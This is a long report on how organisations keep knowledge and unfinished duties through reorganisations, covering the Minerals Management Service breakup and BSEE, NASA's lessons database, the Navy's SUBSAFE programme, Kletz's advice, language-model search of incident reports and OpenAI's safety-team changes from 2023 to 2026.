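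*Live investigations* each need a lead investigator, a deadline and someone to look after the evidence. The US National Archives and Records Administration's *Checklist for Securing Federal Entity Records in Drawdown* requires agencies to keep any records under a legal hold, an instruction to preserve material for a court case. But a safety investigation may have no court case attached. If nobody takes it over, it can stay officially open while witnesses forget what they saw and the company repairs the broken equipment.

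The successor must follow up *open recommendations* that the old unit made to others and answer those that auditors made about the old unit. The archives' checklists deal only with records, but an office could copy Britain's procedure for parliamentary questions. The National Archives' *Parliamentary considerations* explains that unanswered questions normally become the new minister's responsibility as soon as the government announces the change. The old department sends over the text of each question, its reference number, the name of the MP who asked it, and contact details for the official dealing with it. Without a similar list of recommendations, each office could mistakenly assume that the other is handling one, and a company that dislikes the recommendation has no reason to correct them.

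*Records* need a custodian who can find them and knows who may see them. In *Memorandum to Federal Records Management Contacts*, Fischer (2025) told American agencies that it was "imperative" to identify a successor for every discontinued function. The successor becomes responsible for the records and for requests to see them. The checklist from the National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) also includes searching staff desks and continuing to pay for cloud storage. An agency that cancels the wrong software contract may lose access to ten years of interviews.

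In Britain, The National Archives' *Machinery of Government and organisational change* recommends that the old and new bodies form a joint team, with its own budget, to manage the handover. The team should transfer both the files and the information that explains them. Otherwise the new body may be unable to account for past decisions or give evidence to an inquiry.

*Confidential sources* depend on a promise that may rest only on the old unit's policy. Under eCFR's *Transfer of Records from the Custody of One Executive Agency to Another* (2009), access restrictions imposed by a statute or executive order survive a transfer between federal agencies, but the agencies involved can agree to lift restrictions that an agency imposed itself, and the rule doesn't require them to ask the source. HSSIB's witnesses have the stronger kind of protection because theirs is in an Act of Parliament. Somebody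 has to tell other sources who now holds their evidence and whether the promise still applies, or they may reasonably stop talking.

*Staff* know things that were never written down. The British procedure for parliamentary questions assumes that the officials who were drafting the answers will move with the work. If they don't, the new office will have nobody who can answer the questions it takes over. The National Archives' *Planning for machinery of government change* therefore requires the two organisations to plan for unwritten knowledge as well. Interviewing a departing investigator can capture some of it.

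*Outside contacts* include the companies that report incidents, the laboratories that test broken parts, and investigators abroad. Someone must tell them whom to ring, or reports may go to an unread mailbox.

The *duty to report in public* is easy to drop because people inside the organisation can manage without the report. If no one takes over writing a report like AEOD's annual one, outsiders can no longer check whether the rest of the handover worked.

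When there is no successor, NARA may take early custody of senior officials' permanent emails, according to its *Email and Electronic Messages Transfer Checklist and Instructions* (2025). That preserves the evidence for historians, but an archive won't interview the remaining witnesses or ask a company whether it has replaced a valve.

### The breakup of the Minerals Management Service

On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people and causing the largest marine oil spill in American history. At the time, the Minerals Management Service leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of their revenue and enforced safety rules on them. The Department of the Interior decided to separate these jobs, renamed the agency as an interim step, and finished the separation in October 2011.

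| Successor | What it received | Position after July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Natural Resources Revenue | Collecting and auditing royalties | Still separate |
| Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM) | Resource evaluation, planning and leasing; inspection of offshore wind for the time being | Merging with BSEE |
| Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) | Inspections, investigations, penalties and preparation for oil spills | Merging with BOEM |

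The division left one of the old conflicts in place. BSEE was to take over inspecting wind farms only when there was enough activity to justify it, so the bureau that leased seabed to wind developers also inspected their work. A later review by the National Academy of Public Administration, described by Petroleum News, recommended moving those inspections to BSEE, and the department did so in 2023.

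BSEE had clear legal powers and a safety mission from the start, but other parts of the handover went badly. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the bureau more than four years after it opened. Its report, *Oil and Gas Management* (2016), found that BSEE still investigated accidents under policies written before Deepwater Horizon, several of them in the name of the Minerals Management Service. After the disaster, investigators had already criticised these policies for giving too little guidance on planning an investigation, collecting evidence and checking quality.

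One of the old policies made an Accident Investigation Board, created in 2009, responsible for analysing incidents for trends. The board stopped work after the disaster, and BSEE's managers at the time saw no need for its function, believing it was enough to collect and store the incident reports. In 2016 the policy still assigned the duty to the defunct board. The reorganisation is only partly to blame, because officials told GAO that the board had never produced a report even under the old agency.

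GAO found other gaps that a handover list might have caught:

- *Records.* BSEE's special investigations unit listed its cases in a spreadsheet that showed little more than whether each was open or closed. Individual investigators kept the interviews and photographs in paper files. The bureau had ordered an electronic system in 2014 but wasn't using it.
- *Authority.* The old handbook let regional directors choose the members of an investigation panel, while the special unit's own rules gave that choice to its chief. Both documents were in force.
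- *Outside contacts.* Many of the unit's investigators had worked in law enforcement, and oil companies took it for a criminal investigation team. Some BSEE officials thought this made people less open about the causes of accidents.
- *Open recommendations.* In 2012 GAO had advised the department to complete a database for tracking recommendations from outside reviewers. In 2016 that recommendation was itself still open.

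BSEE also reversed one of the reforms made after the disaster. In 2011 it had made regional environmental staff report to a division chief at headquarters, so that regional managers concerned with oil production couldn't overrule them. In February 2015 it put them back under the regional directors, without giving a reason in its planning documents. In 2016 headquarters halted a trial of a new inspection method, partly because, according to GAO, it had not made proper use of advice from regional staff with years of experience in similar inspections.

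The bureau eventually repaired much of this. GAO lists all nine recommendations from its 2016 audit as implemented, most of them between 2016 and 2020. The one on analysing trends took longest, and BSEE issued the last document that GAO cites for it in October 2021, ten years after the bureau opened. But some of these closures are weaker evidence of repair than they seem. For example, GAO had asked for a plan to introduce the electronic case system and closed the recommendation when BSEE produced one. For the recommendation on trends, GAO cites a revised handbook, extra training and a new way of classifying incidents, but no analysis of the incidents themselves. According to Energy Workforce's *Offshore Oil and Gas Oversight Removed from GAO High Risk List* (2021), GAO put offshore oversight on its list of high-risk programmes in 2017 and took the restructuring off it in 2021.

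### Putting the bureaus back together

On 10 July 2026 Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed an order that combined BOEM and BSEE in a new Marine Minerals Administration. The Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* justifies the merger by saying that the two bureaus duplicated each other's managers and computer systems and already shared offices in several cities. It also argues that companies' operational failures, rather than the regulator's structure, caused Deepwater Horizon, and that the safety rules written since then remain in force. An offshore industry association quoted in Rigzone's *DOI Plans to Merge BSEE, BOEM* adds that two agencies administering the same law can be inconsistent and slow.

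A 2011 federal investigation, however, found that the old structure, which combined leasing and safety in one office, caused "internal tensions and a confusion of goals" and made the agency easier to pressure, according to *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (Jared Huffman's office, 2026). Both accounts can be true, since a company can cause a blowout that a stronger regulator would have prevented. The lead investigator called the merger "exceedingly reckless". Walter Cruickshank, a former offshore regulator, thought safety could still get proper attention if the department designed the new agency well.

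The 2026 order handles some parts of the handover well. It transfers the bureaus' obligations along with their powers, mentions records, and cancels any older delegation that conflicts with it. The directors of the two bureaus keep the authority they need until the new director tells them otherwise, so inspections shouldn't stop during the move. Keeping revenue collection separate also preserves one of the main reforms of 2010.

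The order is weaker on safety's place inside the new agency. The director has nine months to establish "clear internal lines of authority" for safety enforcement, so the merger began before anyone had settled who could overrule an inspector. The order doesn't mention open recommendations. Those addressed to BSEE or BOEM presumably count as obligations, but no one is specifically responsible for answering them. Interior was already slow to act on such advice. GAO (2026) reported in June that the department had implemented one of GAO's 14 priority recommendations in the past year. Because both bureaus belong to the same department, their records can move without NARA's approval.

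Burgum said he wanted more inspectors, but the administration proposed cutting the two bureaus' combined staff by 20%. Both are possible if the cuts fall on administrators. The order requires a report on the inspection programme within a year. Comparing the number of experienced inspectors before and after the merger would show whether he succeeded.

### Two AI institutes with new names

Britain and the United States each set up an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models. The British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. That June, the US Commerce Department remade the American one as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both kept testing models, but their later histories differ considerably.

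| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier remit | Testing and guidance on risks to public safety, national security and individual rights | Testing for misuse, loss of control and harm to society |
| Later remit | Voluntary standards; security risks such as cyberattacks and weapons; weaknesses in foreign models | Security risks and crime; bias and free speech are no longer a focus |
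| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024; work with five developers by 2026 | Voluntary access from leading developers before and after the change |
| Money | $10 million a year in fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026 | About £66 million a year |
| Published work | Joint test reports with Britain in 2024; a critical evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek in 2025; no longer publishing research by November 2026 | Joint test reports with the United States in 2024; the *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025 |

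The British change seems mostly to have narrowed the institute's remit. The institute kept its technical leaders and continued to work on loss of control as well as misuse. But people who worry about biased systems lost the institute's work on bias, and they can't tell from its output whether anyone else in government has taken that work up. When an office drops a subject, its unfinished work on that subject needs a new owner, just as it would if the office had closed.

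CAISI at first looked like a successful transfer too. It kept the test agreements and later worked with more companies. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* lists Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI alongside OpenAI and Anthropic. But the centre lost two directors within three months. The White House removed the first, Collin Burns, after realising he used to work for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026, leaving the centre without a permanent head (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The acting director, Arvind Raman, also runs the standards agency that CAISI belongs to.

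CAISI still had no permanent head that November. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that its staff were answering to the White House and that it had stopped publishing its research. Reporting directly to the White House could help a small unit get urgent findings to people who can act on them, but it also brings the testers closer to officials who have political reasons to welcome or suppress a result. Without publications, outsiders can't tell which is happening. CAISI may be testing more models than ever, and its results may be excellent, but other laboratories can't check or learn from them.

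Funding also limits the centre, whose budget stayed flat for three years while its work grew. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress in July 2026 that the centre could use more money, partly because the experts it needs can easily earn more at private companies. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* describes a bill that would write CAISI into law and provide $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thought the centre needed closer to $100 million. The bill would make CAISI harder to abolish, but a statute alone wouldn't make it publish or keep it independent of the White House.

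### Two boards without a clear heir

The US Cyber Safety Review Board investigated major computer break-ins. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021, using the NTSB as a model. Its members were government officials and private experts who served part-time. In 2024 it published a report that severely criticised Microsoft, whose security failures had let Chinese hackers read American officials' email.

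On 20 January 2025, the first day of President Trump's second term, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board. The board was in the middle of investigating how a Chinese group known as Salt Typhoon had broken into American telephone companies. The department invited the dismissed members to reapply but named nobody to finish the investigation.

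Other agencies inherited parts of the work without anyone assigning it to them. The FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency were already pursuing the hackers, and in August 2025 they and their allies published technical advice on detecting them. That advice helps telephone companies find intruders, but it doesn't explain why the companies and the government had missed the intrusions for so long, which was the question the board existed to answer. The board couldn't compel anyone to give evidence, and some of its private members worked for companies with an interest in its findings. Those were good reasons to redesign it, but the department could have let it finish the report first, or asked a smaller group to complete it.

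The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the Texas City explosion, has so far survived several attempts to close it. Trump's first administration repeatedly proposed ending its funding, but Congress kept funding it. In 2025 the White House again proposed closing the board, this time by the end of September 2026, arguing that the Environmental Protection Agency and OSHA already had capabilities that overlapped with the board's. Congress still included money for the board in the spending law it passed in January 2026.

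The three bodies' work overlaps, since all of them may investigate the same explosion. But the two proposed successors enforce rules, while the board looks for causes and can't fine anyone. The law also keeps the board's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, but it doesn't protect an OSHA inspector's findings in this way.

Open recommendations would be an even harder problem. The board often addresses its recommendations to these same two agencies, and the law gives each of them 180 days to reply in writing. If they took over the board's work, they would have to follow up on criticism of themselves. Congress could avoid this by giving the open recommendations to an inspector general or to GAO. If Congress only ended the board's funding, the agencies would still have a legal duty to reply, but nobody would be left to read the replies.

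### How to recognise a working successor

A few requests can distinguish a working successor from a nominal one. An auditor, a journalist or a member of the successor's own board could ask for the following:

- *One old case file, chosen at random.* A working successor can produce it within days, including the interviews, and knows who may read it. BSEE in 2016 would have had to find the right investigator's cabinet.
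- *The last investigation it inherited.* A working successor has published the result or explained in writing why it stopped.
- *The inherited recommendations, with dates.* On a working list some are complete, some rejected and some overdue. If every entry has the same status as on the day of the transfer, nobody is using the list. If all of them closed in the same week, somebody probably cleared it.
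- *An occasion when it used an inherited power against somebody's wishes.* Two quiet years may just mean that nobody needed stopping, so this one takes patience.
- *A finding that embarrassed its parent body.* CAISI can't pass this test in public while it publishes nothing, whatever it tells the White House in private.
- *Calls from people who used to ring the old office.* If reports have dropped sharply, the auditor should ring a few of those people and ask whom they would tell about a near miss today.

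Making these requests at six months, and again at two years, would catch most gaps while the old unit's staff still remember where things are. A new office should have a few months to settle in, but BSEE's early gaps lasted for years partly because its managers had grown used to them.

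## Keeping lessons in use through records, training and audits

A successor office can inherit all its predecessor's files and still repeat the mistakes they describe. A lesson is in use when it changes a decision. Storing it lets people find it if they look, but the person making the decision often doesn't know there is anything to look for.

In August 1993 NASA lost contact with the Mars Observer spacecraft while its transmitter was off, which left investigators with little evidence of the cause. The lesson was that a spacecraft should send data to Earth during critical moments. GAO's *NASA* (2002), an audit of how the agency learns from past missions, explains that the designers of Mars Polar Lander did not apply it. The lander could not transmit during its descent, and it was lost on 3 December 1999. A review board had to work out the probable cause without that data. The unfolding of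 the legs seems to have triggered a false signal that the lander was on the ground, so its engines shut down too early. Transmitting would have told engineers more about what to fix on the next lander, though it wouldn't have saved this one.

### One lesson in four forms

NASA could have recorded the lesson from Mars Observer in at least four ways.

| Form | What it might contain | How it reaches a designer | What happens when its authors leave |
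|---|---|---|---|
| Database entry | A page on Mars Observer that recommends transmitting during critical events | She searches for it | The text survives, but nobody is left to explain it or to mention that it exists |
| Training story | An engineer's account of waiting for a signal that never came | She attends the course | It fades unless somebody has recorded it and keeps it in the course |
| Procedure | A question about transmission on the checklist for design reviews | A reviewer asks her | It lasts as long as the reviews do, though reviewers may start accepting any answer |
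| Engineering requirement | A rule that landers must transmit during descent unless a named official grants a waiver | Her design has to meet it | It keeps working, but a successor who doesn't know the reason may waive or delete it |

The requirement, like the shut-off switch at the invented plant, works even when people have never heard of the incident behind it, which makes it the most durable of the four. It is also the most expensive. Every requirement adds cost or weight, and a very small probe may have a good reason not to transmit. An organisation that turned every lesson into a requirement would soon have more rules than its engineers could follow. Someone must also keep the rules up to date, and nobody did this for Amoco's specifications after the merger with BP.

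A story told in training reaches the fewest people, but it explains why the rule exists, which an official needs to know to judge whether a waiver is safe. A serious lesson should therefore be kept in more than one form.

### NASA's lessons database

NASA began its Lessons Learned Information System on paper in 1992 and moved it online a few years later. By 2002 it held more than 900 lessons. NASA required managers to consult it before major milestones and to submit their own lessons.

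In June and July 2001, GAO surveyed all 192 programme and project managers it had identified at NASA, and 115 (60%) gave usable answers.

- 27% had not known about the database before the survey.
- 43% had submitted nothing to it in the previous two years, while 23% had submitted at least one lesson.
- 58% said that NASA's systems did not let them find the right lessons at the right time.
- About 90% considered themselves very knowledgeable about lessons from their own programme, but nobody claimed to be very knowledgeable about lessons from other centres.

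If the managers who ignored the survey were also less interested in the database, these figures flatter it.

NASA managers said they learned mostly from reviews, briefings and conversations with colleagues. That works until the colleagues leave or a reorganisation moves them, and a database should be most useful then. But one official said it took about two weeks to read through the lessons in it, and nobody checked whether old entries were still relevant. NASA counted how often people searched the database, but not how often they applied what they found. Some managers also feared that admitting a mistake would damage their careers.

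NASA agreed with GAO's recommendations. It improved the search tool, connected the database to a new engineering website in 2005, and told each centre to set up a committee to collect and check lessons. NASA never finalised the strategy that a team of 38 people drafted in 2002.

Ten years after GAO's report, the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Review of NASA's Lessons Learned Information System* (2012) reached much the same conclusion. The auditors contacted the managers of all 32 flight projects launched between January 2005 and May 2011. Of the 28 who replied, 16 had used the database, but only six of those described it as useful. One manager had found nothing helpful, "but we were able to say that we had checked this box". Twelve of the 28 had contributed to the database.

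From 2006 to 2009, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California supplied 47 of the 84 new entries. The laboratory had its own process for collecting lessons, which applied to all its projects, and this is a more likely explanation for its lead than funding. Over three years it received $70,000 for this work and contributed 35 lessons, while the Glenn Research Center in Ohio received about $470,000 and contributed five. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because part of Glenn's money paid for knowledge-sharing across the agency.

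NASA's 2002 and 2005 rules required managers to contribute lessons throughout a project. From 2007, managers had to do so only at the end, when the original manager may have left and the team is about to break up. The NASA Office of Inspector General also found that six of the ten centres did not link lessons to their engineering standards, which made database entries less likely to become requirements.

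The approaching end of the space shuttle programme prompted Kennedy Space Center to record lessons. It entered 80 in 2010, 78 of them about the shuttle, which made its last flight the following year. These entries preserved some of what the departing workforce knew, but later designers still have to search for them.

The auditors doubted that the database was worth the roughly $750,000 a year NASA was spending on it. NASA's chief engineer defended the expense but promised a chief knowledge officer and a new strategy by March 2013. NASA appointed Edward Hoffman to the post in 2012 and kept the database. It is unclear whether managers use it more today, because the inspector general's figures are more than fourteen years old. Their use of it matters more since the departures of 2025, which ended many of the conversations they used to rely on.

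### The loss of the Thresher

On 10 April 1963 the American nuclear submarine Thresher sank during a deep test dive, killing all 129 people on board. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, gave Congress the Navy's best guess at what happened. A pipe joint failed and seawater flooded the engine room. Spray short-circuited the electrical equipment, which shut down the reactor and left the submarine without propulsion. The crew tried to surface by blowing water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but ice probably blocked the air pipes.

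When Thresher sailed, the Navy shipyard's records already contained a warning about the joints. The submarine had about 3,000 of the suspect type. During its last overhaul, the shipyard tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, but did no testing that would have delayed the submarine. Fourteen per cent were substandard, which suggests that more than 400 joints on board were bad.

Within two months the Navy created SUBSAFE, a programme with the narrow purpose of keeping water out of submarines and making sure they can recover if it gets in. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and reactors. SUBSAFE certifies a submarine as follows:

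1. The Navy writes the requirements into the contract and marks on diagrams which parts of the submarine they cover.
2. Everyone who works on those parts produces a signed record of it, such as a weld form or a test result. The Navy calls these records objective quality evidence. It won't certify work without them, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done", and it keeps them for the life of the submarine.
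3. Auditors check a sample of the records and inspect a sample of the installed equipment.
4. The manager responsible for the submarine presents the evidence to a senior official. An engineer with authority over technical standards and a representative of the safety office must both be there, and either can stop the process until someone resolves a problem.
5. After sea trials, the Navy reviews the evidence again before it allows unrestricted operations.

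The rules still apply after certification. Ten years later, a mechanic who opens a pipe covered by the rules has to document the work and restore the pipe to the certified standard, and the Navy inspects critical equipment at set intervals. Mechanics who follow these rules apply the lesson of Thresher even if they know nothing about it.

Separate audits examine organisations rather than individual submarines. Auditors visit shipyards, contractors, the fleet and Navy headquarters to review their procedures and watch people work. The engineers who set technical standards hold formal warrants, much like those NASA issued in 2005 and dropped a year later. The submarine's manager, not these engineers, is responsible for cost and schedule.

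The Navy also makes sure people know the reason for all this. Every year its submarine staff watch a video about Thresher and listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing, and the trainers remind them that people were dying as it happened.

### Twenty years later

By the mid-1980s SUBSAFE had started to decay. The Navy ordered a thorough evaluation in 1984 and set up a separate safety and quality office the following year to strengthen its audits. The auditors found discrepancies, and parts covered by the programme had failed. A group of senior engineers then reviewed the programme, with added urgency after the loss of Challenger. According to Sullivan, they found that past success had made people complacent and that people were beginning to treat the standards as goals.

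All the written requirements were still in force at that point. The Navy found the decline because it checked for it before another submarine sank, and it responded by reorganising to give the auditors more independence. In a later lecture reported by NAVSEA, the command that builds and maintains the Navy's ships, Sullivan described a cycle in which complacency leads to another tragedy.

SUBSAFE also depends on skilled people. Faced with cuts and an ageing workforce, the command began hiring engineers in 1998. It took on more than 1,000 but gained only 300 overall, which implies that about 700 left. The older engineers trained the new ones, but Sullivan still told Congress in 2003 that he worried about whether the command could keep providing enough technical support and oversight.

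### How much credit SUBSAFE deserves

Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes, about one every three years. In the 40 years after SUBSAFE began, the Navy lost one, the Scorpion, in 1968. The Scorpion was not SUBSAFE-certified, and the Navy believes SUBSAFE would not have prevented its loss.

At the earlier rate, the Navy would have lost about 13 submarines in those 40 years, so luck can't explain the improvement. But the earlier period includes two world wars and many primitive submarines. Between the end of the Second World War and the start of SUBSAFE, the Navy lost three: Cochino in 1949, Stickleback in 1958 and Thresher. At that rate, it would have lost about seven in 40 years, with about a 1% chance of losing no more than one.

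Even that comparison credits SUBSAFE with preventing kinds of accidents it doesn't address. Cochino sank after a battery explosion and Stickleback after a collision. If only Thresher counts, the Navy could have expected about two such losses in 40 years, with roughly a 10% chance of none. The record is therefore consistent with SUBSAFE working but doesn't prove it, particularly since submarine design improved over the same period.

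Some more direct evidence also comes from January 2005, when the submarine San Francisco struck an undersea mountain at high speed. One sailor died, but the submarine surfaced and returned to port, the kind of recovery SUBSAFE is meant to make possible. The audits of the 1980s are evidence too, because they caught lapses that could have led to a loss.

Other organisations may find SUBSAFE hard to copy because it has one purpose and one type of vessel, while NASA's database covers subjects as different as solar panels and building work. NASA did try to learn from it. The NASA/Navy Benchmarking Exchange's *NNBE Progress Report* (2003) describes how a NASA team studied SUBSAFE in the second half of 2002 and reported on 20 December. Columbia broke up six weeks later, too soon for the study to have changed anything.

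### Writing the reason beside the rule

Trevor Kletz, a British chemical engineer who advised the company ICI on safety, spent much of his career collecting examples of accidents that had happened before. In *Lessons from Disaster* (1993) he argued that organisations have no memory because only people remember, and they move on. His main remedy was to add a note to every instruction, code and standard, explaining the reason for it and describing an accident that following it would have prevented.

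The invented chemical plant might have a rule that maintenance must approve any change of solvent. This looks like bureaucracy to a new purchasing manager who is trying to cut delays. Kletz would have added two sentences to the rule: "A cheaper solvent once left a residue that jammed a tank gauge. A worker stopped the pump by hand just before the tank overflowed." With these, the manager can see why the rule exists, and that it should probably also cover a new supplier of the old solvent.

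The note also makes it safer to remove the rule. If the plant replaces its float gauges with radar, an engineer can see that this danger has gone and check whether the solvent could cause any other. Without the reason, a successor may keep every rule out of caution or delete some that are still needed.

Kletz's other remedies were similarly practical:

- Never remove equipment or abandon a procedure until you know why somebody introduced it.
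- Describe old accidents as well as recent ones in safety bulletins, and discuss them with staff.
- Check from time to time that people are still following the recommendations made after past accidents.
- Keep a folder of old accident reports in each control room for newcomers to read.
- Teach past accidents to engineering students and to company staff.
- Build better systems for finding old reports.

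Most of these measures cost little, and a folder in a control room can survive a reorganisation at headquarters. But Kletz based them on long experience and many case histories, not on a comparison of plants that did and didn't follow his advice. They also work better for new rules than for old ones, whose reasons may already be lost, as with the retired investigator's recommendations in the twelve-person unit. When companies merge their manuals, an editor who wants a shorter document will be tempted to cut the explanations first.

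### Searching with language models

Kletz's wish for better retrieval now looks more achievable because language models can match reports by meaning even when the wording differs. Recent work gives some idea of how reliable these models are, although much of it is about sorting reports into categories rather than searching them.

Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2025), in *Improving Aviation Safety Analysis*, trained a fairly small language model to classify the human factors behind aviation accidents. Because some causes are rare in the records, they added synthetic examples. They also proposed a test that counts an answer as correct only if the model identifies exactly the right set of causes for an accident.

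Rare categories are a problem elsewhere too. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) used language models to sort AI incidents by type of security weakness, then checked the results against 1,200 incidents labelled by a human reviewer. In one category, which concerns how AI applications store and retrieve text in numerical form, only about 13% of the incidents the models assigned to it belonged there. The reviewer first judged each incident independently but saw the models' votes before making a final decision, which may have made the models look more accurate than they were. Some categories also overlap, so people might reasonably disagree about where an incident belongs.

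A model can classify nearly every record correctly and still return mostly irrelevant reports. Suppose that 50 reports out of 10,000 concern jammed gauges. A model finds 45 of them but also wrongly selects 3% of the other reports, or about 299. Only 45 of the 344 reports it returns, or 13%, are relevant. An investigator can read 344 reports in a few days, so the tool still saves her from reading all 10,000. But a manager who counted the results would think the plant had about seven times as many jammed gauges as it did.

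Invented answers are more dangerous than irrelevant ones. *Building Trust in the Skies* (2026) proposes an aviation safety system that ties a model's answers to a structured store of knowledge. It cites research in which even specially trained models gave false information in 15–25% of their answers to technical questions, including references to regulations that don't exist. A tool for searching lessons should therefore link to the original report, and the engineer should read that report before changing a design.

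Better search also helps only the people who use it. Suppose a designer has a 60% chance of consulting the database, a 40% chance of finding the right lesson if she does, and an 80% chance of acting on it. The first two figures are roughly in line with what NASA's managers told the two sets of auditors. The lesson would then affect her design 19% of the time, and a tool that doubled her chance of finding it would raise this to 38%. If the tool also scanned every new design and automatically sent her the relevant lessons, the figure would reach 64%.

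However, designers would soon stop reading the messages if seven out of eight were irrelevant. An organisation could test the tool on 50 past designs for which its engineers have already identified the relevant lessons, and count both the lessons the tool misses and the irrelevant ones it sends.

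## OpenAI's safety teams, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, OpenAI has had four teams that worked on the risks of advanced AI. None of them kept its original form for three years, whereas SUBSAFE has had the same purpose since 1963. Journalists were the first to report most of the changes at OpenAI, often relying on unnamed sources, and OpenAI disputes part of the most important report.

### Four teams with different jobs

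| Team | Task | What happened to it | Where people and duties went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Research on how to control AI more capable than people | Announced in 2023, dissolved in May 2024 | Staff moved to other teams |
| AGI Readiness | Advice on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can | Ended in October 2024 | OpenAI has said little about its duties |
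| Mission Alignment | Promoting OpenAI's stated mission of making AGI benefit everyone | Created in September 2024, disbanded by February 2026 | Seven staff moved to other teams |
| Preparedness | Assessing whether models could cause catastrophes, and how to prevent them | Set up in October 2023, divided in stages from 2025 | Specialists who report to the head of safety |

When OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, it pledged the team a fifth of its computing power, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. This was in effect a budget, because AI researchers can do little without computing power. The team published its first results that December, on a method that might let people supervise machines more intelligent than themselves. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported in April 2024 that OpenAI had dismissed Leopold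 Aschenbrenner, a member of the team, and Pavel Izmailov, a former member, for allegedly leaking information.

The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the following month, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In a post reproduced in Instapundit's *SKYNET SMILES*, he added that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. If so, the pledge of a fifth hadn't guaranteed the team what it needed from month to month.

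AGI Readiness ended when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. Mission Alignment had only seven staff when it closed, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, took the new title of chief futurist and had left the company by August 2026.

These teams did different work, although press reports often list their closures together as a single pattern. Superalignment did research, Mission Alignment promoted OpenAI's mission, and Preparedness examined the company's models for catastrophic risks. The history of Preparedness is therefore the most relevant to safety review, though the end of Superalignment may have deprived later reviewers of methods they could have used.

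Reporters also disagree about which team took over from which. The Next Web calls Mission Alignment the successor to Superalignment, while Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* describes Mission Alignment as a predecessor of Preparedness, although Preparedness was formed first. A published list of the duties passed to each team would have prevented this confusion.

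### Preparedness before 2026

Preparedness changed leaders quickly. In July 2024, OpenAI moved its first head, MIT professor Aleksander Madry, to research on AI reasoning. OpenAI told CNBC that he would continue to work on safety (*OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*). His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stayed for about eight months, then became a self-described intern on a team that applies AI to health care.

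OpenAI announced neither change publicly. When a reporter asked about Candela in April 2025, a spokesperson said the company had already divided preparedness work among several teams, for areas such as capabilities, evaluations and safeguards. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* also quotes the spokesperson as saying OpenAI had put "all governance under the Safety Advisory Group", an internal committee.

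By then, more than a year before its reported closure, the Preparedness team no longer did all of its original work as a single unit. This helps explain why OpenAI and its critics later disagreed about whether the team still existed.

### What the framework and the advisory group preserve

The Preparedness Framework sets out how OpenAI judges whether a model is too dangerous to release. The first version, published in December 2023, covered cyberattacks, persuasion, models acting on their own, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each kind of risk, staff test the model and compare the results with written thresholds. The Safety Advisory Group judges whether the model has crossed one.

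If every tester left, their successors would still know from a document like this which dangers to look for, what counts as a critical level of ability, and who has to make the judgement. They wouldn't know why a threshold is where it is, or which tests a dangerous model can pass, unless somebody had written that down. Kletz's notes beside each rule would preserve this kind of knowledge.

There is some evidence that the framework kept working through the latest reorganisation, with OpenAI still testing models against its thresholds. On 7 August 2026, about a week after it reportedly disbanded Preparedness, the company paused internal work on its Astra model until the model met stricter security controls. OpenAI's tests had shown that Astra might reach the framework's critical level for cyberattacks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face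 Incident*.

OpenAI said that month that it was rewriting the framework, much of which dated from 2023 (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*). It appears not to have published a new version by the end of November. Candela, who helped to prepare the second version, left the team in 2025, and David Robinson, who also helped to draft the framework, resigned in the autumn of 2026. With such departures, the staff revising a threshold may have nobody to ask why their predecessors chose it.

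The Safety Advisory Group preserves a different part of the function. It can outlast any one team, but it has to judge the evidence that others bring it, and it may not notice if the specialists run fewer tests or ask narrower questions.

In 2025 its leadership also rotated in one-year terms, which OpenAI said balanced continuity with fresh perspectives. The chair that year was Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at OpenAI for five years. The director of Naval Reactors, by comparison, serves for eight years. A chair who will soon return to other work at OpenAI has more reason to avoid antagonising colleagues.

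OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, says that a model needs a safety review before it advances from one stage to the next, and the stages begin with research. This is an improvement on a check that comes only before launch. But the document also says that the resulting decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, which leaves open whether the group has to see a difficult case.

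### The merger of safety and research

On 10 July 2026, Wired reported that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving the company. His work included evaluations of dangerous capabilities. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, who took the new post of vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. According to The Next Web, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

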